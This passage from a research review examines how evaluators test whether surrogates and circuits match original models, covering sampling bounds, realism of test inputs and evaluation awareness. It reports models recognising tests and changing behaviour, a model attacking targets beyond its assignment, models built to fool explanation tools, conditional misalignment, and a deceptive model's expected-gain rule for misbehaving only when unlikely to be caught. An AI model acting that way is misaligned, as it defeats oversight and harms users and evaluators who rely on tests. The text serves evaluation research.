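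On a set of shifted photographs chosen to be difficult, the full network named the right class 7% of the time, an ordinary circuit 60% and a certified circuit 94%. The certified circuit was therefore right, and the network wrong, on at least 87% of the images. Anani and colleagues present this as good generalisation, which is fair for a circuit meant to capture a concept such as "crocodile", but it makes the circuit a poor surrogate for the network on these images. The score also tests each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles.

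### Proving agreement throughout a region

Testing individual inputs, however many, leaves the inputs between them unchecked. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits that provably agree with an image network on every image within a small distance of some known ones. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use an automated verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance in that region. The search starts from the full network and tries removing one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove agreement.

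They compared this with the same search using sampled images instead of proofs. The certified circuits always stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, and the table shows how often the circuits from the sampled search did.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Average parts, sampled | Average parts, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
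| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

A sampled search took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits it found differed from the network by more than the tolerance on some inputs close to the images used to find them. Certified circuits had only a few more parts, so the guarantee mainly added computing time. A circuit within the tolerance can still predict a different class from the network where the network's two highest scores are close together.

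Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the most advanced models, and their own experiments used small image networks. The regions are also small, containing slightly altered versions of known images rather than the new structures, languages or income ranges that caused other surrogates to fail. But they include every small change to the pixels, including many that would never occur in a real photograph, so a circuit can fail this test because of images that the network will never receive.

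## Checking that constructed test inputs resemble real ones

Altered photographs are one kind of constructed test input. Evaluators also write prompts by hand, generate them with language models, stage scenarios, and add random changes to real records. Constructed inputs are easy to produce and can cover situations missing from real data, but they can also mislead. Some could never occur, so agreement on them may not matter. Others are possible, but the original model may detect that they are tests and respond differently than it would in real use.

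### Random changes that produce impossible inputs

Tools that explain single decisions depend heavily on constructed inputs. They typically make thousands of random variations on one input, run the original model on each, and fit a simple surrogate to the outputs. Burger checked how realistic such variations are, using five numbers from US census records: age, education level, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. When noise from a bell-shaped distribution was added to 250 people's records, 72.86% of the resulting variations broke a physical constraint, usually because capital gains or losses became negative.

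Many people have no capital gains or losses, and adding noise to a zero makes it negative half the time. For these people, both values stay at or above zero in only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of variations, and the other 75% are impossible. Noise that preserved the correlations between features still made 73.20% of variations impossible. Drawing complete records from the 150 most similar real people produced no impossible records.

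Noise that preserves correlations produces fewer inputs that are possible but very unusual. In data on breast tumours, the average radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise gave unusual combinations of the two 66.4% of the time, compared with 11.7% for noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both methods gave unusual combinations about 7.4% of the time.

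Burger also compared LIME, a widely used explanation tool, with a version fitted to real records near the input. The two versions ranked different features as most important in 90% of cases, while drawing a second sample of real records changed the top feature in only 8%. LIME's usual surrogates also disagreed more with the original model on nearby real records, with a mean squared difference of 0.0172 against 0.0064. Unrealistic inputs may not be the only cause, because LIME also samples from a wider region. When Burger instead shuffled features among the real records, disagreement barely changed. However, an anomaly detector flagged under 5% of the shuffled records, so this hardly tested the effect of unrealistic inputs.

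Invented conversations can be unrealistic too. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compared users simulated by language models with real users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The real users averaged 4.3 turns per conversation and 113 words per turn. Simulated users who had a persona and a goal averaged 7.9 turns and 75 words. Another type of simulated conversation averaged 4.5 turns when its length was limited, but only 92 words per turn. Matching real conversations on one statistic therefore doesn't make simulated ones realistic in other respects.

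### Comparing the surrogate with a simple guess

Even with realistic inputs, an evaluator needs to know whether a given amount of disagreement is large. Burger's skill score compares the surrogate with a reference that makes a simple guess:

skill = 1 − D(surrogate, original) / D(reference, original).

D is the mean squared difference in probability. The reference always predicts the original's average probability on the inputs used for fitting. A score of 1 means exact agreement, 0 means that the surrogate is no closer to the original than the reference is, and a negative score means that it is further away.

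Suppose the original gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two inputs, the surrogate gives 0.7 and 0.3, and the reference gives 0.5 on both. The mean squared difference from the original is 0.04 for the surrogate and 0.16 for the reference, so the skill is 1 − 0.04/0.16 = 0.75. If the original instead gave 0.6 and 0.4, and the surrogate was still wrong by 0.2 on both, the skill would be 1 − 0.04/0.01 = −3. As with Eshbaugh's fidelity score, the same error lowers the score more when the original's answers are all close to their average.

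In Burger's experiment on a neural classifier, the error was about twice as large close to the explained inputs as it was overall. Skill was also lower there, averaging 0.258 compared with 0.742 overall. Burger scored each of the 50 inputs before averaging, so these skill values can't be recalculated from the average errors. The gap may be smaller for other inputs, because Burger chose ones where the classifier was almost exactly undecided and its answers probably changed quickly nearby.

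### Screening queries for anomalies

Researchers have shown that models can mislead explanation methods by responding differently to test inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed a defence that requires only the model's answers and a set of real inputs:

1. Record the model's answers to the real inputs.
2. For each constructed query, find the most similar real inputs. Measure the typical distance to those with the same answer as the query, d_same, and to those with a different answer, d_other.
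3. Give the query the score d_other / (d_other + d_same).

If d_same is 1 and d_other is 3, the score is 0.75, and the answer is consistent with the answers for similar real inputs. If d_same is 3 and d_other is 1, the score is 0.25, which suggests an anomaly.

To test a model as a whole, the auditor compares the scores of constructed queries with those of held-out real inputs. If the constructed queries score much lower overall, the model may be treating them differently from real inputs. To explain a single decision, the auditor replaces queries that have very low scores, then fits the explanation to the resulting set.

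Carmichael and Scheirer tried this on data about reoffending, credit and crime rates, using both ordinary models and models built to mislead the explanation. They used LIME and SHAP, a tool that divides a prediction among the input features. With a suitable threshold, the test detected every misleading model with no false alarms. On the reoffending data, the defended explanations showed that a model relied on race, which had been hidden in the ordinary explanations.

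For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked, but for LIME it had to be between 0.11 and 0.12. An auditor who didn't already know which models were honest would be unlikely to choose a threshold in such a narrow range. LIME's threshold is harder to set because honest models can also give odd answers to unrealistic queries. The models in these experiments followed simple rules based on one or two features, so the results are little evidence of how well the defence would work on a language model.

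### How often language models recognise tests

Language models can often tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Within each company's family, the newest model did best.

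Some of this ability may come from recognising a writing style. Differences between the models that wrote the real transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most natural. The method also can't show whether a model would think about testing without being asked, or whether it answers the question honestly.

The gap can be much larger for standard evaluations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as evaluations or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from each type of evaluation as evaluations, but only 5.38% of those with real users. The conversations it classified as real therefore made up 94.62% of real use and at most 1.1% of any type of evaluation, a ratio of at least 86. The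 cues in its reasoning were mostly obvious ones, such as exam-style questions.

Another approach is to count how often a model mentions testing in its reasoning without being asked. The table includes results from *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests. The studies used different judges and definitions, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

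| Model | Inputs | Signs of awareness in the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.2 | Two groups of alignment tests | 1.2% and 26.8% |
| Six open models | Tests of honesty | 0.17% to 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | 41.1% to 50.6% |

Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. The share of tests the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while the share in which it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who tracked only unprompted mentions would have thought awareness was falling.

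A model's internal values might reveal that it has recognized a test, even when its output doesn't mention it. Heidari and colleagues used these values to separate tests from real prompts in all six open models they tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the internal signal barely predicted which outputs would mention testing, and it may partly reflect differences in subject or style between the two sets of prompts.

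Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether three kinds of method for reading the model's internal values could predict the symbol, and none did so reliably. When the prompt identified the model as one of those that use the symbol, it marked 99.7% of questions from a standard multiple-choice exam, but only 5.0% of harmful requests from one set. It also marked 14.8% of the real conversations in WildChat, so a model can mistake real use for a test.

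### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Several experiments have found that models' awareness of being tested can change their behavior. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal values to suppress such reasoning, which in some cases made misaligned actions more likely. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that they were being evaluated greatly reduced the influence of their own values on their answers.

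That last result also suggests that most of the models had not already suspected a test, since the note would have changed little if they had. Few had mentioned one. Other studies have found that awareness of testing has only small effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most a small effect on open models' answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared models' reasoning about cues in users' messages with their reasoning about cues returned by tools. Excluding runs that mentioned testing shrank the difference by no more than 0.002 for any model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing much more than earlier models, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

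OpenAI made a similar check on 54,218 simulated coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% among tasks where neither model mentioned testing, so the improvement is not explained by cases where a model said it suspected a test. Like the study of preference cues, this check can't exclude runs in which a model recognised a test and didn't mention it.

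A model that recognizes a test can also behave worse, if it decides that its actions will have no real consequences. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment and often considered whether the setting was simulated. The institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions. Evaluators can't dismiss such attacks, because in earlier security incidents other models wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

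The evidence therefore supports an effect in some settings, though its size and direction vary. Evaluators have sometimes discounted results because of this effect. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three staged scenarios, such as one about blackmail, because the model often recognised them as tests. Apollo Research likewise concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in its brief testing of Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

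An agreement test has the same weakness. Suppose the large email model protects customers' account details whenever it detects signs of a test, but not always with real customers. A small model trained on its answers to invented emails will learn to protect the details too. Testing both models on more invented emails would then show high agreement on a behaviour that the large model doesn't always show with real customers.

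### Training a classifier to tell tests from real inputs

An evaluator can check whether constructed test inputs resemble real ones by training a classifier to distinguish the two, then measuring its accuracy on examples it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of each, accuracy well above 50% suggests that the original model might also be able to distinguish them.

The accuracy also indicates how much disagreement rates could differ between constructed and real inputs. If the best possible classifier has accuracy A, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 2A − 1, which is the most that a disagreement rate can differ between them. An accuracy of 75% would allow a difference of up to 50 percentage points, and 52% would allow up to 4. A trained classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so high accuracy is good evidence that the inputs differ, but low accuracy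 is weaker evidence that they are alike.

The classifier's scores also show which inputs the test neglects. Let s be the probability it gives that an input is real. If it is well calibrated and trained on equal numbers of real and test inputs, then

s = p_real / (p_real + p_test), so s / (1 − s) = p_real / p_test.

If a classifier gives an input probability s of being real rather than constructed, the density ratio is s/(1 − s). An email with s = 0.9 is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely in real use as in the test, while one with s = 0.2 is a quarter as likely. If emails scoring 0.9 make up 2% of the test, they make up about 18% of real use, so the evaluator should add more of them. If the classifier was trained on different numbers of real and test inputs, the ratio must be multiplied by the number of test inputs and divided by the number of real ones.

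The largest ratio could in principle serve as R in the earlier bound on disagreement, but estimates of it are unreliable. Changing s from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the ratio from 99 to 999, and few classifiers are calibrated that precisely. Very rare inputs also have almost no effect on the classifier's accuracy. If one real email in 10,000 contains a trigger that no test email has, and the two sets are otherwise alike, even the best possible classifier reaches only 50.005% accuracy.

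A classifier may also rely on irrelevant differences. Li and colleagues found that models' writing styles differ, so an evaluator who includes the replies should have the same model write them for both the real and constructed sets. If invented emails stand out only because they lack signatures, the evaluator can add signatures and train a new classifier to see what else differs.

Williams and colleagues used a similar test to improve simulated coding sessions, in which a language model invents the responses of software tools. A second model, the judge, saw one real and one simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a matching copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services, the judge chose the simulated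 ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding work, the figure was 42.6%. A classifier trained on many examples might have found more differences than these judges, which worked from written instructions.

### Drawing queries from real use

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by using real inputs. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. All three of their measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. An evaluator could give the same shortened conversations to an original model and its surrogate.

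Even a test that uses real messages can be unrealistic if its simulated environment differs from the real one. The researchers used their method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. Their largest error was for cases where the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather than from using older conversations.

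Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, but public ones can help. Predictions based on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat predictions correctly identified which would misbehave more, where guessing would give 50%.

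Past conversations can't represent uses that don't exist yet, such as those made possible by a new tool. They may also omit some current uses. Williams and colleagues, for example, excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among others. A previous model wrote the earlier replies, so they don't include the surrogate's own mistakes. A random sample of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

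## How much a clean sample of queries rules out

The rarer the disagreements an evaluator wants to rule out, the larger the random sample must be. If a test finds no disagreements, the true rate may still be above zero, but the number of queries limits how high it could be.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose two models disagree on a share p of states under some query distribution, and an evaluator draws n states independently. Each state has a chance of 1 − p of showing agreement, so the chance that all n do is (1 − p)^n. To find the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time, set

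(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, it follows that n·p ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

An evaluator who sees no disagreement in n queries can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean queries, the limit is about 0.03%.

The 3/n rule comes from medicine. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact version for small drug trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who have not seen a particular complication use 3/n as the 95% upper limit on its rate, provided that n is above 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests of AI models, where no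 harmful answers to 520 prompts would put the rate of harmful answers below 0.57%. Higher confidence requires a larger numerator, such as 4.6 for 99%. For zero failures at a test size of one million, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a limit of 5.3 in a million, which corresponds to 99.5% confidence. If the sample contains one disagreement, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The limit applies only to the query distribution that produced the sample. For another distribution, the evaluator has to multiply it by the largest density ratio, as with the earlier bound. With the ratio of 5,000 from the three-region example, 10,000 clean queries give a useless limit of 150%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 1.5 million clean queries.

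The rule also assumes that the queries are independent. Evaluators often write a few templates and make many versions of each, and models that agree on one version will probably agree on the others. A standard correction, which Kaur uses, divides n by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 queries count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%. Neighbouring states in a rollout cause the same problem.

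Evaluators who sample several answers per state should say whether n counts states or answers. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2 report, which found harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. Readers can estimate what share of prompts produce harmful behaviour, but not what share of responses are harmful, because the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

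### A situation with probability one in a million

Suppose one email in a million contains a trigger that makes the large email model give out account details, and the small model never does so. A random test of 10,000 emails includes the trigger with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. To have a 95% chance of including it, the evaluator needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000001), or about 3 million emails. A system that answers a billion queries a day would receive the trigger about 1,000 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mismatch in scale between test sets, which typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, and models in use, which answer billions a day.

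The table shows how often a test would find no disagreement. It follows Kaur's calculation and extends it to a rate of one in a million. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

| True disagreement rate | 520 queries | 2,100 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
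| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Even 3 million clean queries would be consistent with a disagreement rate of one in a million, or 1,000 disagreements a day in a system of that size. Ruling out more than one a day would take 3 billion clean queries. These figures also assume that the models disagree every time the trigger appears. If the large model gave out the details only half the time, the evaluator would need twice as many queries.

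Clean samples don't help an evaluator choose between two surrogates. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes this problem for a model before and after extra training. Two thousand rollouts of each version typically contain no failures, so the evaluator can't tell whether the training made failures rarer. Comparing two models takes many queries even when failures are fairly common. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 queries for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

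### Why averages mislead and how to report percentiles

Like an overall disagreement rate, an average KL divergence can hide what happens on rare states. A mean of 0.01 could come from a divergence of 0.01 on every state, or from a divergence of 10 on one state in 1,000 and zero on the rest. The 99.95th percentile, the value that 99.95% of states do not exceed, is 0.01 in the first case and 10 in the second. The 99th percentile would miss the large differences because they affect only 0.1% of states.

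A percentile calculated from a sample may be lower than the true one. To allow for this, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, derive an upper bound. The evaluator sorts the n measured values from smallest to largest, chooses a safety margin ε, and reports the value in position k, where k is (p + ε)·n rounded up. For the 99th percentile, p is 0.99. The reported value is too low only if at least k of the sampled values fall below the true percentile. Each value does so with probability p, so

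probability that the bound holds = F(k − 1; n, p),

where F is the binomial probability of at most k − 1 successes in n independent tries, each with probability p. Two rows of their table of sample sizes show what this requires:

| Percentile | Margin ε | Confidence | Queries needed | Value to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.04 | 95% | 59 | The largest |
| 99th | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 | The sixth largest |

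The first row restates the 3/n rule, since the chance that all 59 values fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. For the 99th percentile, the largest of 299 values would also work as an upper bound, but the sixth largest of 1,049 gives a tighter one because it typically lies near the true 99.4th percentile rather than the 99.7th.

An evaluator should report the bound with its confidence level, the number of independent queries and the query distribution. The largest value in the sample and the state that produced it are also worth reporting, but the true maximum may be much higher.

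Evaluators can extrapolate to percentiles too high for the sample to bound. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful output, then fitted a trend to the ten highest estimates. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and the results depend heavily on which ten queries happen to rank highest.

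### The worst inputs for three circuits

In the same paper, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the largest disagreements between language models and three published circuits, each a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believed performed one task. The tasks were:

- **Indirect object:** two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other. The model must name the recipient.
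- **Docstring:** a Python function comes with partly written documentation. The model must name the next parameter to describe.
- **Greater-than:** an event lasts "from the year 1694 to 16", for example. The model must finish the second year with a number above 94.

To run a circuit by itself, the researchers gave the network a second input of the same kind and made every connection outside the circuit carry the values from that input. If the circuit alone determines the network's predictions, the second input should not change them. For each task, they drew 1,000 test inputs and 1,000 second inputs and paired each test input with each second input, making a million pairs. They measured the KL divergence of the circuit's predictions from the full network's. They also tested another million pairs per task, matched as in the original studies. In the indirect-object task, for example, matched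 inputs mention the same place and object.

| KL divergence | Indirect object | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed freely: mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Mixed freely: 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Mixed freely: maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Matched: mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Matched: 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| Matched: maximum | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

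The million freely mixed pairs are not independent, because each input appears in 1,000 of them. The researchers suggest counting them as 1,000 samples in the percentile formula, which gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005.

In the worst pair for the indirect-object circuit, Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany. The full network predicted "Tiffany", while the circuit predicted "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the network outside the circuit. The top ten are weak evidence for this, since four of them use the same sentence about a kiss. But grouping all the pairs by object also showed especially large divergences for kisses and necklaces. The researchers did not look for the mechanism, and the data contained only eight objects.

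For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same second input, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit usually predicted "file" even though the function in the test input had no such parameter. The researchers could not statistically confirm any pattern across the other failures.

The greater-than circuit did better. In its ten worst freely mixed pairs, its most likely answer always matched the network's. The divergence was high because the test input allowed only a few answers, such as those above 94, while the second input allowed almost any number. In six of the ten worst matched pairs, the top answers differed, but the divergence was at most 0.60. After 1520, for example, the network's top answer was 30 and the circuit's was 21, both acceptable.

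Mixing the inputs freely raised the mean divergence about ninefold for the indirect-object circuit and 26-fold for the greater-than circuit. The researchers defend this stricter test by arguing that places and objects play no part in finding the recipient, according to the published explanation of the indirect-object circuit, so changing them should do no harm. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that small changes in how researchers replace the rest of the network can greatly change a circuit's score. They argue that the replacement method partly determines what task the circuit has to perform, so a score means little without a description of the method.

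The average is more misleading for the matched pairs, where the indirect-object circuit's maximum is 15 times its mean, compared with about three times for the freely mixed pairs. A mean of 0.59 does not show that the circuit sometimes names the giver as the recipient with high confidence, as it did in all ten of the worst matched pairs that the researchers list.

### Later work on circuits

Later studies have found more mismatches. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) ran the indirect-object circuit on sentences that repeat the recipient's name. The circuit was almost always right, but on one set of sentences the full network scored the right name higher only about 89% of the time. Someone who studied the circuit alone would have overestimated the full network's accuracy.

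Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that a network can use different circuits for differently worded versions of one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for two groups of sentence templates shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can word the task in endless ways. Similarly, Rai and colleagues found that most circuits failed to carry over in at least one direction between variants of a task.

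In small image networks, Hadad and colleagues took circuits that researchers would normally accept after trying a single set of replacement values, and checked them against a continuous range of values. Only 33% to 63% of these circuits stayed within the tolerance, depending on the images and the method. Circuits found with an automated verifier all stayed within it and were about the same size as the others.

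Extreme scores do not always mean that a circuit has failed. Scores like the one Rai and colleagues used divide by the full network's effect on the answer, so they can become huge when that effect is close to zero. For one sentence, Wu and colleagues saw the error on such a score rise from 0.267 to around 80 as they made the circuit larger. KL divergence doesn't use this division, so a near-zero divisor can't explain the failures of the indirect-object and docstring circuits, which are also clear from the words those circuits predicted.

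### Sampling by region

An evaluator who can identify rare regions in advance can decide how many queries to draw from each. In the three-region example, region C contained 0.01% of states, and the models disagreed on all of them. The table compares three ways to divide 10,000 queries. Proportional allocation gives each region a share of the queries equal to its share of states. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall disagreement rate by making each region's number of queries proportional to p·√(D(1 − D)), where p is the region's probability and D is its disagreement rate.

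| Allocation | Region A | Region B | Region C | Standard error of overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,900 | 99 | 1 | 0.038 points |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,334 | 0.054 points |
| Neyman | 9,355 | 645 | 0 | 0.033 points |

To recombine the results, the evaluator calculates the disagreement rate in each region and weights it by the region's natural probability. With equal allocation, a typical test might find 3 disagreements in A, 167 in B and 3,334 in C, so the estimate is

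0.99 × 3/3,333 + 0.0099 × 167/3,333 + 0.0001 × 3,334/3,334 ≈ 0.149%.

The true rate is 0.1585%. Dividing the total number of disagreements by 10,000 would give 35%, because the test drew from C far more often than real use does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that the weighted estimate is right on average for any allocation that gives every region at least one query.

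Equal allocation makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise, but it shows clearly that the models disagree throughout C. With proportional allocation, the evaluator would see one disagreement in one query, which is compatible with any rate in C from about 5% to 100%. A simple random sample of 10,000 queries would miss C entirely 37% of the time. Neyman allocation assigns no queries to C because the results there never vary, so more queries there would not make the estimate of the overall rate more precise. It is therefore a poor choice when C is the region that matters for safety.

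In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the regional rates beforehand. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) starts with ten queries in every region and uses the results to decide where to run the rest. In this example, the first ten queries in C would reveal the problem. *TS-Neyman* (2026) recommends a minimum number of queries per region, and the 3/n rule can set that minimum. For example, it takes about 300 clean queries in C to show that the models disagree on less than 1% of states there.

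If equal allocation found no disagreements, the 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate would be 0.09% in each region. The chance that all three limits hold could be lower than 95%. Using 98.3% confidence for each would ensure 95% overall, but would raise the limits to about 4.1/n, or 0.12%. Adding up regional limits gives too high a limit for the overall rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this problem for medical risks. With proportional allocation and no disagreements, the weighted 95% limits add up to 0.07%, while the 3/n rule applied to all 10,000 queries gives 0.03%.

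### When nobody can name the dangerous region

Evaluators can't draw extra queries from a region they don't know about. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 random queries without a disagreement can't rule out an unknown region where the models disagree on every state if that region's probability is 0.03% or less. That limit is three times the probability of region C.

Guessing which kind of input contains a trigger and sampling more of that kind may raise the chance of finding it. Suppose the one-in-a-million trigger occurs only in emails with attachments, which make up 1% of all emails. One in 10,000 emails with attachments then contains the trigger, so using 5,000 of the 10,000 queries on them raises the chance of finding it from 1% to 39%. If the trigger is unrelated to attachments, the chance stays at about 1%, and if it occurs only in emails without them, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

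Some methods form the groups automatically. Rai and colleagues cluster inputs by which connections in the network contribute most to each answer. This can reveal groups that nobody had thought to name, but a trigger that is missing from the data can't form a group. Liu and colleagues sort test questions by how much a smaller model's answers vary across ten attempts. Their method needed 22.9% fewer graded answers on average for the same precision. However, a trigger wouldn't make the smaller model's answers vary if that model had never learned about it, so this method could place questions containing the trigger among the easy ones.

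## Whether surrogates miss hidden triggered behaviour

A surrogate fitted to ordinary inputs may never learn what the original model does when a trigger appears, and a test on ordinary inputs won't reveal the difference. How much this matters for safety depends on whether serious misbehaviour would occur only in rare states, and whether surrogates sometimes learn it anyway.

### Why misbehaviour might be rare

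Training corrects faults that come up often. Suppose a developer trains the large email model on a million conversations and corrects every bad reply. A fault that appears in one conversation in 100 receives about 10,000 corrections, while a fault that appears in one in 10 million has about a 90% chance of receiving none. Testing has a similar effect, because developers fix the faults they see. The faults left in a finished model therefore tend to be ones that training and testing seldom reached, even if the model is not hiding anything. Hilton (2024) similarly argues in the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current training methods improve average behaviour but guarantee little about the worst case.

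Deception would add another reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers an AI system that behaves well in training on purpose, so that it has a chance to misbehave later. Such a model would act only when it expected to gain. If success is worth G to the model, getting caught costs it L, and its chance of success is p, it gains on average only when

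p·G > (1 − p)·L, which means p > L/(G + L).

If getting caught is nine times as bad for the model as success is good, it should misbehave only where its chance of success is above 90%. If the model can recognise tests, few test states would meet that threshold, but many states in real use might. The misbehaviour would then be rare under the evaluator's query distribution but common after release.

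Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of programming answers with security flaws and ordinary helpful answers. Earlier research had found that training on the flawed code alone makes models misbehave well beyond programming, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. With the mixture, misaligned answers to eight standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was flawed code. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned after training on only 20% flawed code. The researchers also trained models first on flawed code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. These models, too, could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained cues related to code. Nobody had planted these triggers; the good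 examples had removed the misbehaviour from ordinary prompts but left it in prompts that resembled the bad examples.

### Misbehaviour on ordinary inputs

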